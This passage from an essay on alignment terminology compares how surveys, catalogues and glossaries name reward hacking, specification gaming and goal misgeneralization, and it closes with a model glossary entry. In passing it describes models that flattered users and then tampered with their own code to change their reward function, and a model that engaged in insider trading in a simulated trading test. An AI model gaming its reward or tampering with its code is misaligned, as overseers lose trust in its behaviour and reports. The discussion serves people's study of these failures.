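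The gap is also a poor measure of how serious an exploit is. Suppose two answers are worth 5 and 10, and the proxy scores them 10 and 20. The gaps are −5 and −10, but the proxy ranks the answers correctly, so training on it would do no harm. Wang and colleagues themselves define a misspecified reward as one that ranks answers wrongly. The formula therefore doesn't put flattery and tampering on a common scale, even though both are exploits of "the proxy gap".

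The tables of contents of the two alignment surveys list no section on how the authors chose their papers. If a term appears in neither survey, readers therefore cannot conclude that the authors searched for it and found nothing.

### A survey that searched for the newer names

Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, publish their search, so readers can see its limits. They reviewed research on multiplicity, the differences in behaviour between models that perform about equally well. Multiplicity is closely related to underspecification, which is a property of the training process rather than of the models it produces. Researchers often call the collection of models a "Rashomon set", but they also call it a "set of good models", a "set of competing models" or an "ε-level set".

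Ganesh's group searched two databases for three terms. "Rashomon" returned 178 papers, "model multiplicity" 153 and "set of good models" 38. Removing duplicates cut the total from 369 to 339, so at most 30 papers turned up under more than one term. The group read the 339 and kept 80.

An overlap of less than 9 per cent does not show that these are three nearly separate literatures, because most of the 339 papers were irrelevant. Some used "Rashomon" or "model multiplicity" in subjects unrelated to machine learning. A better measure would be how many of the 80 relevant papers appeared under more than one term, but the published totals do not include that number.

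The authors acknowledge in their conclusion that "multiplicity" and "Rashomon sets" became prominent only recently, so they may have missed relevant work that used other terms. One obvious candidate is "underspecification", which they did not search for. They clearly knew the word, since they cite D'Amour's paper and list two measures with "underspecification" in their names.

This could affect the review's findings as well as its coverage, because a survey meant to unify a field can misreport the field's existing divisions as gaps in the research. Only about 24 per cent of the 80 papers dealt with differences in anything other than models' predictions or explanations, and Ganesh and colleagues describe those other forms as underrepresented. One of them is variation in how well models perform in changed situations, which D'Amour's stress tests examined. Some of the apparent shortage may be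 work published under the older name, and running the search again with "underspecification" would show how much.

Retitling also created a little extra work for the review. Different repositories listed the same paper under different names, so software missed some duplicates, which had to be removed by hand.

### Catalogues of examples

A catalogue collects cases instead of papers, so a reader can recognize a behaviour without knowing any of its names. Victoria Krakovna's public list of specification gaming examples is the best known in alignment. Its title uses only one of the competing terms, but Ji and colleagues refer readers to it from a section headed "Reward Hacking". They cite the list under "Krakovna" and DeepMind's 2020 post under "Victoria et al.", so a reader could miss that Krakovna is also the first author of the post.

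The collection that Dharna and colleagues published in August 2026 is also organized by behaviour. They gathered cases from papers, interviews and blog posts, and asked researchers for new first-hand accounts. They sometimes went back to the people involved to check details. They also opened an online repository where others can submit cases.

The sources are better documented than is usual for such stories, but the collection can't be used to estimate how often systems misbehave. It mostly leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as a simulated stock-trading job in which a model engaged in insider trading. It also includes successes, such as an unexpected and brilliant move by the Go program AlphaGo, so anyone who wants only cases of reward exploitation has to pick them out.

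Catalogues preserve evidence well, and a detailed description can remain useful after several changes of name. They are less suited to borderline cases, unless the entry also includes what the system's training rewarded.

### What glossaries say about the two failures

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has the largest official glossary of AI terms. Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues (2023) explain how they built it in *The Language of Trustworthy AI*. They took definitions from technical standards, research papers, textbooks and other glossaries, and deliberately avoided choosing one correct meaning for each term. Of the 511 terms, 218 have at least two definitions. The glossary is a spreadsheet with separate columns for synonyms, related terms and clarifying notes.

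Those columns would suit alignment well, because near-synonyms need to be listed separately. But when the team found no written definition of a term, it sometimes used the definition of a similar one, which could make two near-synonyms look identical. The document describing the method mentions neither reward exploitation nor goal misgeneralization. NIST's *Glossary* page still describes the spreadsheet as a beta version and the work of showing how terms are related as ongoing.

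The revision history of the *Inner Alignment* entry on the Alignment Forum's wiki, which readers can edit, records a dispute over names. One passage explains that some researchers use "goal misgeneralization" as a synonym for inner misalignment, while others regard it as only one type. Another passage calls goal misgeneralization an example of an inner alignment failure and describes it in terms of a "mesa-objective", the objective of an optimizer inside the trained system. That description is not neutral, because Langosco's definition of goal misgeneralization does not require such an optimizer.

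The meaning of "inner alignment" also varies between revisions. Some define it as a learned optimizer sharing the objective of its training process, while one defines it as the model trying to do what humans want. A model trained on a flawed objective could meet the first definition but not the second. The page history preserves both definitions, but most readers see only the current page.

Other documents define the two failures without being glossaries. The table compares their entries.

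| Document | Name for reward exploitation or its cause | Treatment of goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Reward hacking | A separate failure, sometimes hard to distinguish |
| *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* | Goal misspecification, or outer alignment failure | A separate failure that can occur in the same system |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 safety report | Specification gaming | A separate source of misalignment that can combine with the other |
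| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Goal misspecification | A separate failure, spelled "misgeneralisation" |
| Wang and colleagues | Reward hacking | Listed as synonymous or closely related |
| Alignment Forum | Outer alignment, for the problem of specifying what people want | A synonym for inner misalignment, or one type of it |

All six use the same name for goal misgeneralization, apart from spelling, but they disagree about what it is related to. The names for reward exploitation vary, and some refer to the cause rather than the behaviour. "Goal misspecification" describes a mistake by the developers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (DeepMind, 2025) uses "specification gaming" in much the same way, saying it occurs when the specification is flawed. By that definition, a faulty reward would count even if no system had yet exploited it.

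That report also gives an example in which both failures occur. Researchers trained models in settings that allowed minor exploits, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. The models occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change their reward function. The training settings were flawed, and what the models learned there carried over to a new situation in an unintended way. A glossary that allowed only one heading per case would leave out one of the two failures.

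### Have any of these documents changed usage?

No study appears to have tested whether a survey, catalogue or glossary in this area changed which papers later authors cite or what they call the phenomena they study. Recent papers contain only scattered evidence.

Later papers, such as *The Veto Variable* (2026), generally use "goal misgeneralization", but researchers had adopted that term before Ji's survey appeared, so the survey cannot have started the change. It may have helped spread the term, but it did not settle what the term means, since Wang's group still listed it with names for reward hacking three years later.

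Nothing similar has happened with the paper by Skalse's group. In May 2025, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* cited it as a paper on "reward hacking" and dated it 2025. In November 2026, Marklund and colleagues cited it as a paper on "reward gaming" from 2022. Both titles were therefore still in use four years after the change, and a program that matches references must now handle two dates as well as two titles.

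Efforts to improve vocabulary can also add to it. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, July 2026), published three months after the survey by Wang's group, uses "proxy-quality gap" for the difference between a score that a computer can calculate and the true quality of the work. This is close to the "proxy gap", but Akhbari's score can cover the whole record of how a system reached its result. The same paper calls this difference "evaluative taste" as well. The new term separates systems that judge ideas badly from systems that rarely propose good ones, which need different repairs, but readers now have three terms to connect.

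Citation counts alone would not show whether a survey had helped rejoin two literatures. Researchers who learn from it that the literatures are related may cite the survey instead of the original papers, so direct citations between the literatures could fall even as more people learn about both. A more informative test would be whether researchers who cite the shortcut survey are more likely than similar researchers who don't to compare their methods with ones developed under another name.

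### A model entry for goal misgeneralization

A useful entry would state relations as clearly as the shortcut survey does, give concrete cases as a catalogue does, and list synonyms and related terms separately, as NIST's spreadsheet does. It would also give dates, so that readers know which name to expect in an older paper. One possible version follows.

**Goal misgeneralization** (also spelled "misgeneralisation") occurs when a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one, although its training reward was correct. The term describes behaviour and does not imply that the system contains an optimizer. Some authors also apply it to systems trained without rewards.

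An agent that runs past a coin is an example of goal misgeneralization if its training rewarded it only for getting the coin. A boat that circles to collect points is reward hacking, because its training rewarded those points.

Langosco's and Shah's groups published the key papers under the current name in 2022. Ramanauskas and Şimşek corrected one of the original experiments in 2023, and Abdel Sadek's group studied prevention in 2025.

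Older names:

| Name | Dates | Difference from the current term | Where to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization daemon, inner optimizer | From 2016 | Assumes an optimizing process inside the system | Online alignment forums |
| Reward-result gap | 2018 | Taken literally, includes incompetent agents | Leike and colleagues, 2018 |
| Mismatch between design and revealed objectives | 2018 | None that matters for most purposes | Ortega, Maini and DeepMind's safety team, 2018 |
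| Inner alignment failure, inner misalignment | From 2019 | In the strict sense, requires a learned optimizer | Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 |
| Objective robustness failure | 2020 to 2022 | None, as the same researchers replaced it with the current term | The 2021 version of the coin paper |

Near-synonyms:

| Name | Difference | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| Causal confusion | The system mistakes what causes an expert's actions, and may fail without pursuing any goal | de Haan and colleagues, 2019, then Chen and colleagues, 2024, for the connection |
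| Shortcut learning, Clever Hans behaviour | Covers any reliance on an unintended cue, including by systems that only classify pictures | Geirhos and colleagues, 2020, then Steinmann and colleagues |
| Underspecification | Describes a training process that could return many equally good models | D'Amour and colleagues, 2020 |
| Multiplicity | Describes the variation among those models | Ganesh and colleagues |
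| Reward misidentification | The fault lies in a reward learned from people's judgements | Tien and colleagues, 2022 |

Researchers disagree about whether inner misalignment is a synonym for goal misgeneralization or a broader category, and whether reward tampering can be a form of goal misgeneralization. This entry was last checked in December 2026.
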